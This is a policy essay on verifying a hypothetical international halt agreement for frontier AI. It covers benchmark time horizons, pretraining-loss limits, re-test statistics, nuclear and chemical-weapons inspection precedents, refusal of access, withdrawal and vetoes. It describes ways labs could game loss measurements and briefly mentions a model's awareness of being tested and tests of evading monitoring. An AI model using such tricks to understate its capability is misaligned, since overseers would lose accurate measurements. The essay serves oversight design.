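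Some critics go further and doubt that such tasks resemble real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data OpenAI and Google had published on their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its own employees. Arden would surely cite such results. They are good reasons to reconsider where to set the halt threshold, but they don't contradict a finding if the states agreed to define the threshold by the benchmark.

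### When models outgrow the tasks

On May 8, 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours with its task suite were unreliable. An analyst can locate the 50% point only with tasks that the model fails, and the suite had few left. This had already made the horizon estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 imprecise, at 12 hours with an upper confidence limit of 60 hours.

The warning concerns the suite in use at the time. On November 20, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working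 week.

Models were still weak at tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A test for the ability to automate AI research would need tasks like these, which are the ones human graders are most likely to disagree on.

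Longer tasks postpone the problem, but timing two experts on each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of skilled work, and models keep improving in the meantime. If an agreement promised more tests whenever a score was disputed, those tests might therefore not have been written yet.

However, a very imprecise measurement can still support a finding. In METR's larger suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. The true figure could have been four hours or eleven, but the whole interval lay above two hours. If the halt threshold is low enough that the whole interval lies above it, Arden gains little by objecting that the interval is wide. Drafters therefore have reason to put the threshold well inside the range that existing tasks can measure.

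### Pretraining loss as an alternative

Some of these disputes would go away if the halt threshold used pretraining loss instead. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Its loss on a text is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. In this example it is 2, the same as if the model were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

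Testers take this measurement before reinforcement learning (RL), the second stage of training, in which developers reward a model for things like solving problems and writing working code. The measurement requires no scaffold or grader, so Arden could not dispute the choice of either. Repeating it with the same model and text gives practically the same number every time, so a demand to re-test would delay the finding by perhaps a day.

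Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for perplexity as a shared measure. In Pachocki's view, intelligence comes from training a better predictor of data, most other AI techniques are ways of harnessing that intelligence, and better prediction is the main source of surprising new abilities. A benchmark covers only the abilities its designers thought of, whereas a fall in loss (log-perplexity) may warn of others. Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7 but does not know what they will be.

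That window may be close. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times faster than before. An unreleased OpenAI model had a loss of 0.732 in November. At that rate, a successor would reach 0.70 about eleven weeks later.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. The most obvious is that loss leaves out everything a model gains from RL. He illustrates this by comparing the losses of OpenAI's own models with their scores on an Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

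| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. Kaplan therefore treats loss as evidence of the least a model can do, not the most, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). Under a halt agreement, a loss below the limit could support a finding, but a loss above it could not clear a model.

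Developers can also game the measure. A lab trying to stay within the limit would want its loss to look worse than it is, which is easy to arrange. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and since −ln 0 is infinite, a single Z in the test text makes its loss infinite. An auditor would notice that at once, but 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's post, lists several subtler tricks, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, adding a second training objective, or leaving a mismatch in format between the test text and the training data. These need not hurt the finished product, so a company gives up almost nothing by using them, whereas a lab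 that wants a bad score on a broad capability index must either sell a worse model or lie.

Even two honest labs can't directly compare their raw loss figures if they split words into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does. If a word carries two units of surprise, a model that reads it as one token has a loss of 2 on it, and a model that reads it as two tokens averages 1 per token. Measuring loss per character removes this difference, and OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments were easy. States would find it harder to agree on the test text. OpenAI used code from its own repository, which no foreign inspector could expect to receive. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes the sample's small size as another weakness. A text that the technical body kept secret would work better,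 but Arden could allege that it had leaked into the training data and made the loss look too low.

Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining alone would push labs toward small base models with very heavy RL. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, misbehavior scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest, which suggests that strong pretraining may help alignment. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary because the largest model was also the most aware of being tested. The two companies' positions are closer than they appear. Pachocki names advances outside pretraining as a problem with the proposal, and Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning alongside capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues would also accept a loss limit as one component if competent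 outsiders audited it.

### Testing until the answer changes

If any favorable result can block the finding, repeating a noisy test helps the state under review. Suppose Arden's model could complete 55% of all the projects that testers might set, and the halt threshold is 50%. A test of 100 projects has a standard error of about 5 points, so the model's true score is about one standard error above the threshold. If errors are normally distributed, a single test will put the model below the threshold about 16% of the time.

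Arden asks for five tests. Each has that 16% chance of coming out below 50, so the chance that all five come out above the line is 0.84^5, or 42%. Arden thus has a 58% chance of at least one result below 50. If the agreement lets it rely on its lowest result, it will escape a finding more often than not, even though its model is over the line and the testers did nothing wrong.

Averaging the five scores removes this advantage. The standard error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of tests, so five tests divide it by about 2.24. The model is then 2.24 standard errors above the threshold, and the average falls below the threshold only about 1% of the time. Averaging also protects Arden from an accuser who keeps requesting tests of a model just below the threshold until one score is above it.

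The number of tests must be fixed beforehand. If Arden may stop as soon as the running average dips below 50, its chance of avoiding the finding within five tests is about 20%. Most of that comes from the 16% chance on the first test. Each test also needs new projects. Running the same hundred projects five times averages out random variation in the model's performance, but doesn't correct for projects that happen to be unusually hard for it. Five independent tests would take 500 projects, and few test designers have that many in reserve.

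Pooling can't remove an error that all the tests share. If poor elicitation lowers every score by 1.5 standard errors, a model that should score one standard error above the threshold will on average score half a standard error below it. Averaging five tests then raises the chance of missing the crossing from 69% to 87%, and makes the wrong result more convincing.

### The Threshold Test Ban dispute

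The United States and the Soviet Union spent years arguing over a bias of this kind. On July 3, 1974, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit was to take effect on March 31, 1976. Neither country ratified the treaty at the time, but both said they would observe it.

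Each government had to estimate the other's yields from distant seismometers. Seismologists convert the magnitude of the signal, m, into the yield in kilotons, Y, with the formula m = a + b log Y, whose constants depend on the ground. American scientists had calibrated theirs mainly in Nevada, where they knew the yields. The hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs much of the signal. The old, cold rock under the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, transmits it well, so the same bomb produces a larger signal there.

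The difference in geology has a large effect on magnitude. One published pair of formulas is m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y for Nevada and m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y for Semipalatinsk, where m is the seismic magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. By the Semipalatinsk formula, a Soviet test exactly at the 150-kiloton limit has a magnitude of 6.08. An analyst who put that magnitude into the Nevada formula would get about 465 kilotons, three times the limit. American officials knew they had to correct for the geology, but they disagreed about how much, and too small a correction made lawful Soviet tests look like violations.

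In January 1984, President Reagan told Congress that the evidence was ambiguous but that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the 150-kiloton limit. Later reports repeated the charge. The Soviet Union denied it and accused the United States of exceeding the limit itself. Many independent seismologists thought the American correction was wrong, and in 1986 the CIA changed its method, which lowered its estimates by about a fifth. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the Soviet tests, taken together, were consistent with the limit.

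The treaty's 1974 protocol already contained a remedy. The two governments were to exchange geological data and the yields of two past explosions from each distinct testing area, so that each could calibrate its formula for the other's ground. But the exchange depended on ratification, and the Reagan administration wouldn't seek ratification without better verification. It wanted on-site measurement with a cable buried near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the yield can be calculated from the wave's speed. Moscow preferred to negotiate a ban on all tests, and critics in the United States suspected the administration of raising verification problems partly to avoid such a ban.

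New talks opened in November 1987 and led to the Joint Verification Experiment. On August 17, 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and on September 14 an American team measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk. Both sides could compare the cable readings with the seismic record of each blast. The two governments signed a new verification protocol in June 1990, and the Senate approved the treaty 98 to 0 that September. The treaty entered into force on December 11, more than sixteen years after its signature and almost seven after Reagan's first formal charge, when the Soviet Union had already carried out its last nuclear test.

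In this case the United States was probably wrong, and the Soviet Union had a good objection to the accusation. The Soviet Union could still have settled much of the matter sooner by publishing some yields, and the United States could have obtained them by ratifying the treaty. More explosions would not have helped while analysts used the same faulty conversion to estimate each yield. The governments needed an explosion that both could measure by a second method.

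For AI, the equivalent would be to calibrate before a dispute arises. The technical body and every member's experts could test the same few older models on the same projects until they understood why their scores differed. This would show whether one team's elicitation was consistently weaker. It would work less well for a new kind of model that needed new tools, just as a formula for Nevada didn't work for Kazakhstan.

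### Re-tests with a limit

Anti-doping authorities allow athletes only one re-test. At collection, the athlete's urine goes into two sealed bottles, A and B. If the laboratory finds a banned substance in the A sample, the athlete may ask for analysis of the B sample and may attend or send a representative, but loses this right by not asking promptly. The re-testing ends if the B sample confirms the finding; otherwise, the athlete is cleared of that test result.

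A halt agreement could copy the single request and the deadline, but it should not copy the way the two results are combined. Doping laboratories mostly test whether a substance is present, and a correct method rarely gives conflicting results, whereas AI scores are noisier. Arden's model is one standard error above the line, so two independent tests would both come out above it 71% of the time. A rule that required B to confirm A would therefore let the model through 29% of the time. Pooling the two scores cuts this to about 8%. A different team should run the re-test, because a second analysis by the same laboratory can't reveal a flaw in its method.

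In 2018, members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) disagreed over which team should investigate a poisoning. On March 4, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, and his daughter Yulia with a nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia and asked the OPCW to check the British identification of the poison. Russia denied responsibility and called a meeting of the OPCW's Executive Council, where it proposed a joint British-Russian inquiry involving the OPCW. The council rejected the proposal on April 4, with six votes in favor, 15 against and 17 abstentions.

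Russia presented the inquiry as a way to establish the facts, and an innocent state might want to see the evidence against it. But the accused state would have been a partner in the inquiry, with a say in the work and any conclusion. In doping cases, by contrast, an athlete may watch the laboratory open the B sample but doesn't help write the report. The abstentions suggest that many governments preferred not to take sides, though they may have had other reasons.

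The OPCW's own check was quick. Its team collected samples, designated laboratories analyzed them, and on April 12 the organization confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. It did not say who had made or used it. Two days later Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that a Swiss laboratory had found signs of a different agent, called BZ. The OPCW explained that a control sample, sent to the laboratories to check their work, had contained a precursor of BZ. A technical body could sensibly include models of known ability in its AI tests as controls, but it should be ready to explain those results too.

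## Refusing access and leaving the agreement

Arden could avoid a dispute over the score of 57 by refusing to let the technical body test the model at all. Refusal attracts more attention than delaying a visa or demanding another test, and it probably breaks the agreement, but it can last for years. Most of the evidence on what happens after a refusal comes from nuclear inspections. There is also a recent AI case in which a cooperative company let evaluators in but kept much of what they saw from the public.

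### What the technical body needs

A full investigation of Arden's lab would need four things, and outsiders have a good substitute for only one of them.

| Needed | What it would show | Who can supply it | Substitute from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Whether it can do the set tasks | The developer | Tests of a public version, if there is one |
| Training records | How the lab made the model and how fast its successors are improving | The developer | Leaks |
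| Compute logs | How much arithmetic each run used | The developer or the owner of the chips | Chip sales, power use and satellite images |
| Staff interviews | Whether the records are genuine and complete | Staff, if the state lets them speak freely | People who have left the company or the country |

Access to a model is of little use to inspectors if it is the wrong model. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest running the test in a sealed area of the chip that accepts only code both sides have approved, and checking that the model there matches the one the lab trained or uses. They warn that existing chips may not be secure enough to resist a determined state.

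Compute logs have to be almost complete. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which a data center logs what its chips did, and inspectors re-run some of the declared jobs in a facility both sides trust. The operator then has to show that too little chip time is left over for a forbidden run. Suppose Arden has 10,000 H100s, which provide 300,000 chip-days in 30 days. At about 10^15 operations a second per chip, 12,000 chip-days are enough for 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. A gap of 4% in the logs could therefore hide a run over the limit.

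Some of the most useful records are ones an outsider would not know to ask for. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what Anthropic shared privately for a review of its February 2026 risk report, including an internal review of the report, results from monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research, and the questions from a staff survey.

### Grounds for refusal

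A government that refuses access will usually give one of four reasons, and each can be sincere.

Protecting trade secrets is the most obvious ground for refusing access. Training records show which ideas worked, and a rival that read them could skip months of failed experiments. Arden may also claim military secrecy if its armed forces use the same model or data center. A third ground is the security of the model's weights (its learned numbers), because every person or machine with access to them is another route for theft.

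Arden might also suspect the inspectors of spying, with some historical reason. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi government communications. Arden could raise the same suspicion about testers who had worked for its competitors.

These three reasons justify restricting how the testers work more than they justify refusing them access. Testers can use an isolated machine in Arden's own building, leave their devices outside, and report a score without describing the training method. But the restrictions also make the test worse, because elicitation may require training the model further, which is hard to do well without knowing how the lab trained it.

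A state can also write grounds for refusing inspectors into its domestic law. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but the law that the United States passed in 1998 to carry out the convention lets the president deny an inspection that may threaten national security. In the summer of 2025, Iran passed a law that suspended cooperation with the IAEA and made inspections depend on approval from its Supreme National Security Council. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can't use its domestic law to excuse a breach of a treaty, but this rule doesn't get inspectors into the country.

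### METR at Anthropic

The best current evidence on access to an AI developer comes from a company that granted it voluntarily. METR evaluators worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the evaluators' work was equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time jobs and that they held about 15 interviews. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of the data it received in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The list covers pretraining, reinforcement learning, training compute, forecasts and the scores of unreleased models. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

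Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR writes that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The redactions included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities.

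METR could still reach and publish its main conclusions. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The public evidence is the Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which METR found rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

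Private access affected what outside evaluators could conclude about a possible threshold crossing. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. In the private version, it added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A technical body with only the public report would have had much less reason to suspect a crossing.

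Outside evidence can sometimes make up for a weak file. In May, METR (2026) found that the evidence in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. METR accepted the claim anyway, partly because of its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and partly because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in any key field. Both kinds of evidence were available because the model was on sale, and neither would be available for a model that Arden's lab uses only in-house.

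In the METR case, the evaluators also saw more than everybody else did. In a halt regime, the technical body might likewise see the full records while the political council sees a redacted report. The council would then have to idle a country's most valuable companies largely on trust. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details that could show other labs how to go faster. An agreement could let a few cleared experts from several member states read everything and vouch for the summary, though Arden would surely argue about which experts to choose.

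We can't predict how much a company will withhold just from its right to do so. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it redacted nothing. However, the review drew only on the company's internal report, so it contained fewer secrets. METR also acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticizes redactions. International inspectors would need a right of access that neither the company nor its government could withdraw after an unwelcome report.

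### North Korea, 1993

A finding can quickly follow an outright refusal, as it did with North Korea. The country had joined the NPT in 1985 and made its first declaration to the IAEA in May 1992, reporting that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. The inspectors' samples pointed to several operations, so North Korea might have had more plutonium than it admitted. American satellite pictures showed two sites at Yongbyon that looked like hidden stores of nuclear waste. Inspectors could have analyzed the waste to work out how much plutonium the country had made.

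On February 9, 1993, Hans Blix, who then headed the IAEA, asked for a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, calling them military sites with no connection to its nuclear program. On February 25 the board backed Blix and gave North Korea a month to comply. On March 12 North Korea gave three months' notice that it would leave the NPT.

On April 1, before the notice of withdrawal ran out, the board voted 28 to 2, with 4 abstentions, that North Korea was in non-compliance, and reported the case to the UN Security Council. This was 51 days after Blix's request and 20 days after North Korea gave notice. The board could make this finding without establishing how much plutonium North Korea had, because it was enough that inspectors had asked for access they were entitled to and had not received it.

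The finding did little to open the two sites. In May the Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal but imposed no penalty. On June 11, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea suspended it after talks with the United States. A deal in October 1994 froze the country's known plutonium production but put off the special inspection for years, and the IAEA never carried it out.

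### Syria, 2008–2011

Syria was more skillful, letting inspectors in first and refusing access later. On September 6, 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour, in the Syrian desert. The United States told the IAEA in April 2008 that the building had been a nearly finished nuclear reactor. By then Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new structure in their place. Syria said the destroyed building had been an ordinary military one.

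Inspectors visited Dair Alzour once, during a trip from June 22 to 24, 2008. Their samples contained particles of processed uranium, which Syria attributed to the Israeli bombs. The IAEA thought this unlikely and asked to return to the site and to see three others. Syria refused, citing military secrecy and its earlier cooperation.

The agency then spent almost three years building a case from satellite pictures, purchasing records, the samples and information from other governments. In May 2011 it concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor. On June 9 the board found Syria in non-compliance by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions, but the Security Council took no action.

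The board took longer to act on Syria than on North Korea partly because it was making a different finding. It condemned North Korea in 1993 after the country refused a special inspection, but in Syria's case it waited for evidence that there had been a reactor. The IAEA never asked Syria for a special inspection. If Syria had refused one, the board would have had the same grounds as in 1993, although some members might still have been reluctant to use them. The delay did less harm than it might have because the reactor had already been destroyed. Arden's lab, by contrast, would still be running. If Arden admitted the testers for one well-publicized visit and then spent three years discussing the next one, the lab would keep working unless the interim rule stopped it.

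### Iran since June 2025

Iran's current refusal to admit inspectors is harder to judge because it followed an attack. On June 12, 2025, the IAEA board found Iran in non-compliance, and Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States later joined. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed facilities since.

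Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that the IAEA told its members on November 13, 2026, that it did not know exactly where Iran's new enrichment plant was or whether it held nuclear material. The agency also cannot account for Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026), inspectors should normally check such material every month. They have now missed about 17 checks. In the latest quarter, they inspected only the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

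Iran says it will resume full cooperation once conditions permit, but won't discuss the details while the American president threatens more strikes on its nuclear facilities. It also worries that information from inspections could leak, and has complained of an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear program. Iran's ambassador argues in Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) that blaming Iran for the gap in monitoring reverses cause and effect. The United States, Britain, France and Germany call this "stonewalling", and *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (Murphy, 2026) quotes their statement that no technical reason now prevents access. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant access, according to Al-Monitor's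 *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

Iran may be hiding the uranium to keep the option of a bomb, or because anything it reveals could become a target, and its refusal is consistent with both. This matters to drafters of an AI agreement because the "Protective Actions" in the draft by Scher and colleagues include attacks on AI hardware. An inspectors' list of Arden's data centers would also identify targets for those attacks. The threat of attack, though meant to secure compliance, could therefore give an innocent government a reason to keep inspectors away.

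### Refusal as evidence

In AI, a council might be tempted to treat a closed door as an admission. The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Arden's government knows, or can easily find out, whether the model has crossed the halt threshold.
2. If the model is below the threshold, access would clear Arden at little cost.
3. If the model is above it, access would probably lead to a finding and a halt.
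4. States therefore refuse more often when they are over the line than when they are not.
5. So Arden's refusal makes it more likely that the model is over the line.

The first premise is weaker for AI than for plutonium, because a state may not know what a test would show. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of their acceleration came from AI, and a government would usually know less than the lab. But the argument can still hold, because Arden may refuse over what it suspects the test would show.

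The main objection is to the second premise. Innocent states also guard secrets, and the three grounds of trade secrecy, military secrecy and weight security apply to a model that scores 30 as well as to one that scores 57. By Bayes' theorem, a refusal multiplies the odds that Arden is over the line by the ratio of the refusal rate among guilty states to the rate among innocent ones. Suppose the odds start even and 90% of guilty states would refuse. A refusal then raises the probability of guilt from 50% to 90% if 10% of innocent states would refuse, but only to 60% if 60% of them would.

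These rates are invented, but the council can influence the real ones by making access easier for an innocent state to accept. If the technical body asks only for the restricted test on an isolated machine, with Arden's guards at the door, an innocent government loses most of its reasons to refuse. If only 15% of such governments still refused, the probability of guilt after a refusal would be about 86%. Refusing the least intrusive test that would settle the question is much stronger evidence of guilt than refusing full access.

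Even then, the inference can be badly wrong. Iraq had obstructed inspectors for years, but in 2003 it had no stockpiles to hide. After his capture, Saddam Hussein told American interrogators that he had been more afraid of revealing Iraq's weakness to Iran than of what the United States might do. Arden might likewise refuse access because its rivals and investors think its model is better than it is.

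International judges have been careful about what they infer from a state's refusal to hand over evidence. Britain brought the Corfu Channel case after mines damaged two of its warships in Albanian waters in 1946. The International Court of Justice held that a state may rely more freely on indirect evidence when the direct proof lies in another state's territory, but that the indirect evidence must still leave no room for reasonable doubt. Britain itself refused to hand over naval orders, citing secrecy, and the court drew no conclusion against it from the refusal. Applied to Arden, this approach would let the council count a refusal along with chip purchases, leaks and the scores of earlier models, but not base its whole case on it.

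### A finding that refusal cannot block

The council can avoid guessing if the agreement provides for one finding that Arden's developers crossed the halt threshold and another that the technical body could not verify whether they did. If Arden refuses access, the council may lack the evidence for the first finding, but the refusal itself is evidence for the second.

Nuclear safeguards already work this way. Under the standard agreement between the IAEA and NPT members, the board may report a state to the Security Council if inspectors are "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material to weapons. The board used this provision against North Korea in 1993, alongside its finding of non-compliance. A halt agreement could require the technical body to issue a "could not be verified" finding if it has not had a specified kind of access to the current model by a specified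 day. Arden could then dispute only whether the access it offered was good enough, because the finding would not depend on elicitation or a margin of error. The agreement would therefore have to describe the minimum access in detail.

If only a finding that a developer crossed the threshold can lead to a halt, every developer over the threshold has a reason to keep the testers out. Anti-doping rules address the same problem by making refusal to give a sample a violation itself, with a standard ban of four years, so an athlete who has taken a banned steroid gains nothing by avoiding the test. The equivalent for Arden would be a halt for refusing access, which ends once it grants access and the model scores below the threshold. This would be harsh on a state with real military secrets, but that state could end the halt by accepting the limited test.

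The finding should also be worded modestly. "Could not be verified" does not mean that the model is dangerous, and a rival government should not be able to cite the finding as if it did.

### Withdrawal

A state's last way to refuse access is to leave the agreement, which ends the inspectors' right to request it. Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. The state must explain those events and give three months' notice to the other members and the Security Council. It remains bound by the treaty until the notice period ends.

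On January 10, 2003, North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT immediately, on the grounds that it had used up all but one day of its notice period in 1993 before suspending its withdrawal. Many governments rejected this argument, and NPT members have never agreed on North Korea's status. An AI agreement could prevent the same maneuver by stating that the notice period restarts in full when a state resumes a suspended withdrawal.

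*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a four-month notice period for leaving an AI agreement. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that was well behind, then acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed compute limit and starts building a data center for them. Members should have time to leave and stay ahead before the data center is finished. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took around four months, so the notice period should be no longer than that. Finke acknowledges that faster construction would change the figure. Most notice periods in an earlier study of 86 international agreements were longer, with four months at the 28th percentile.

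Finke's reasoning is about protecting members from an outsider, which favors a short period. A halt finding calls for a longer one, because the technical body must be able to finish its work before Arden can leave. Four months would have been more than enough for the North Korean finding, which took 51 days from the request for access, but far too short for the Syrian one. A "could not be verified" finding with fixed deadlines would fit within four months, but a full investigation of a stalling state probably would not. Drafters could keep the four months but bar a state under review from leaving until the technical body reports, up to some maximum, though a government determined to leave might ignore that rule too.

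Omitting the withdrawal clause might not keep Arden in the agreement either. Under the Vienna Convention, a state may leave a treaty that has no such clause if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, normally with at least twelve months' notice. A fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances can also justify leaving in narrow cases. Finke thinks the most likely such change would be a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members.

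A state that withdraws remains responsible for breaches it committed as a member, so the council could still issue a finding about them. But the council would have no inspectors in Arden and no treaty right to order a halt there. Finke assumes that if members can't switch off one another's chips, the main penalty for breaking the agreement would be loss of reputation. A state that had decided to leave would presumably have accepted that loss already.

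### What outsiders could still establish

Once inspectors lose access, the other members would have to rely on their intelligence services and remote measurements. Both are best at finding large amounts of hardware. A data center that draws 100 megawatts, including power for cooling and other equipment, can run roughly 70,000 H100s, which could perform 10^24 operations in about four hours. Satellite pictures and electricity data could therefore show that Arden was able to break a compute limit, but not that it had done so, because the chips might be running AI models for customers instead. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could tell the difference from power use alone if a capable state was trying to deceive them.

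Chips could also report where they are. In one scheme, a chip answers signals from servers at known locations. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometers of the server. Inspectors would not need to enter the building. But manufacturers would have to fit the feature before selling the chips, and a state that extracted a chip's secret key could fake its answers. Scher and Thiergart conclude that verification needs some participation from the monitored country, and that most of the methods they considered needed years of further development. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper with American and Chinese contributors, finds that the available mechanisms vary in maturity.

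People are the other source of information. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogs 28 mechanisms and, for secret projects, ranks whistleblowers and intelligence on known high-risk targets highest. An American financial regulator has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010, and Scher suggests a similar program for AI, perhaps with asylum for the informant's family. There may be only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers who matter, few enough to monitor for unexplained moves to new employers. Such monitoring would become less useful if AI systems took over most of the research.

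These methods probably can't detect small experiments. Scher cites an estimate that developers used less computing power than eight H100s provide to find around half of the algorithmic innovations behind two well-known models. No known method could reliably find every cluster of that size. Testing an idea at full scale takes far more chips and is easier to detect, so outsiders are more likely to notice Arden's next large training run than the research that leads up to it.

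None of these sources can easily replace the test. A foreign intelligence service would need someone inside the lab to learn that Arden's model had scored 57. Its government might then hesitate to share the information for fear of exposing that person. The United States waited more than seven months after the bombing of Dair Alzour before it briefed the IAEA, and by then the inspectors' best evidence was under a new building.

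## Veto power over the finding or its consequences

A state with a veto has less need to keep inspectors out or leave the agreement, because it can let the testers work, hear the result and then vote no. It can also use its veto to protect an ally. Syria never had a veto in the UN Security Council, but Russia repeatedly used its own on Syria's behalf. Arden would be almost as safe with a loyal ally that held a veto as with a veto of its own.

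### Four things a veto can block

The value of a veto depends on which step it blocks. If Arden can block an inspection, the technical body never tests the model, and nobody abroad learns that it would have scored 57. If Arden can block only the finding, the testers have the score, but it has no legal effect. If it can block only the halt decision, the finding is official and other governments can cite it when they restrict chip sales to Arden, but nobody has ordered the lab to stop. If it can block only enforcement, the lab is still under an order to stop, and Arden can prevent only joint penalties for ignoring it.

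An early veto therefore hides more, and a state with a veto at every stage would presumably use the first. But drafters don't have to grant all four vetoes. An agreement could let Arden block sanctions against itself but not an inspection. It could also make the halt automatic, so there would be no halt decision to veto.

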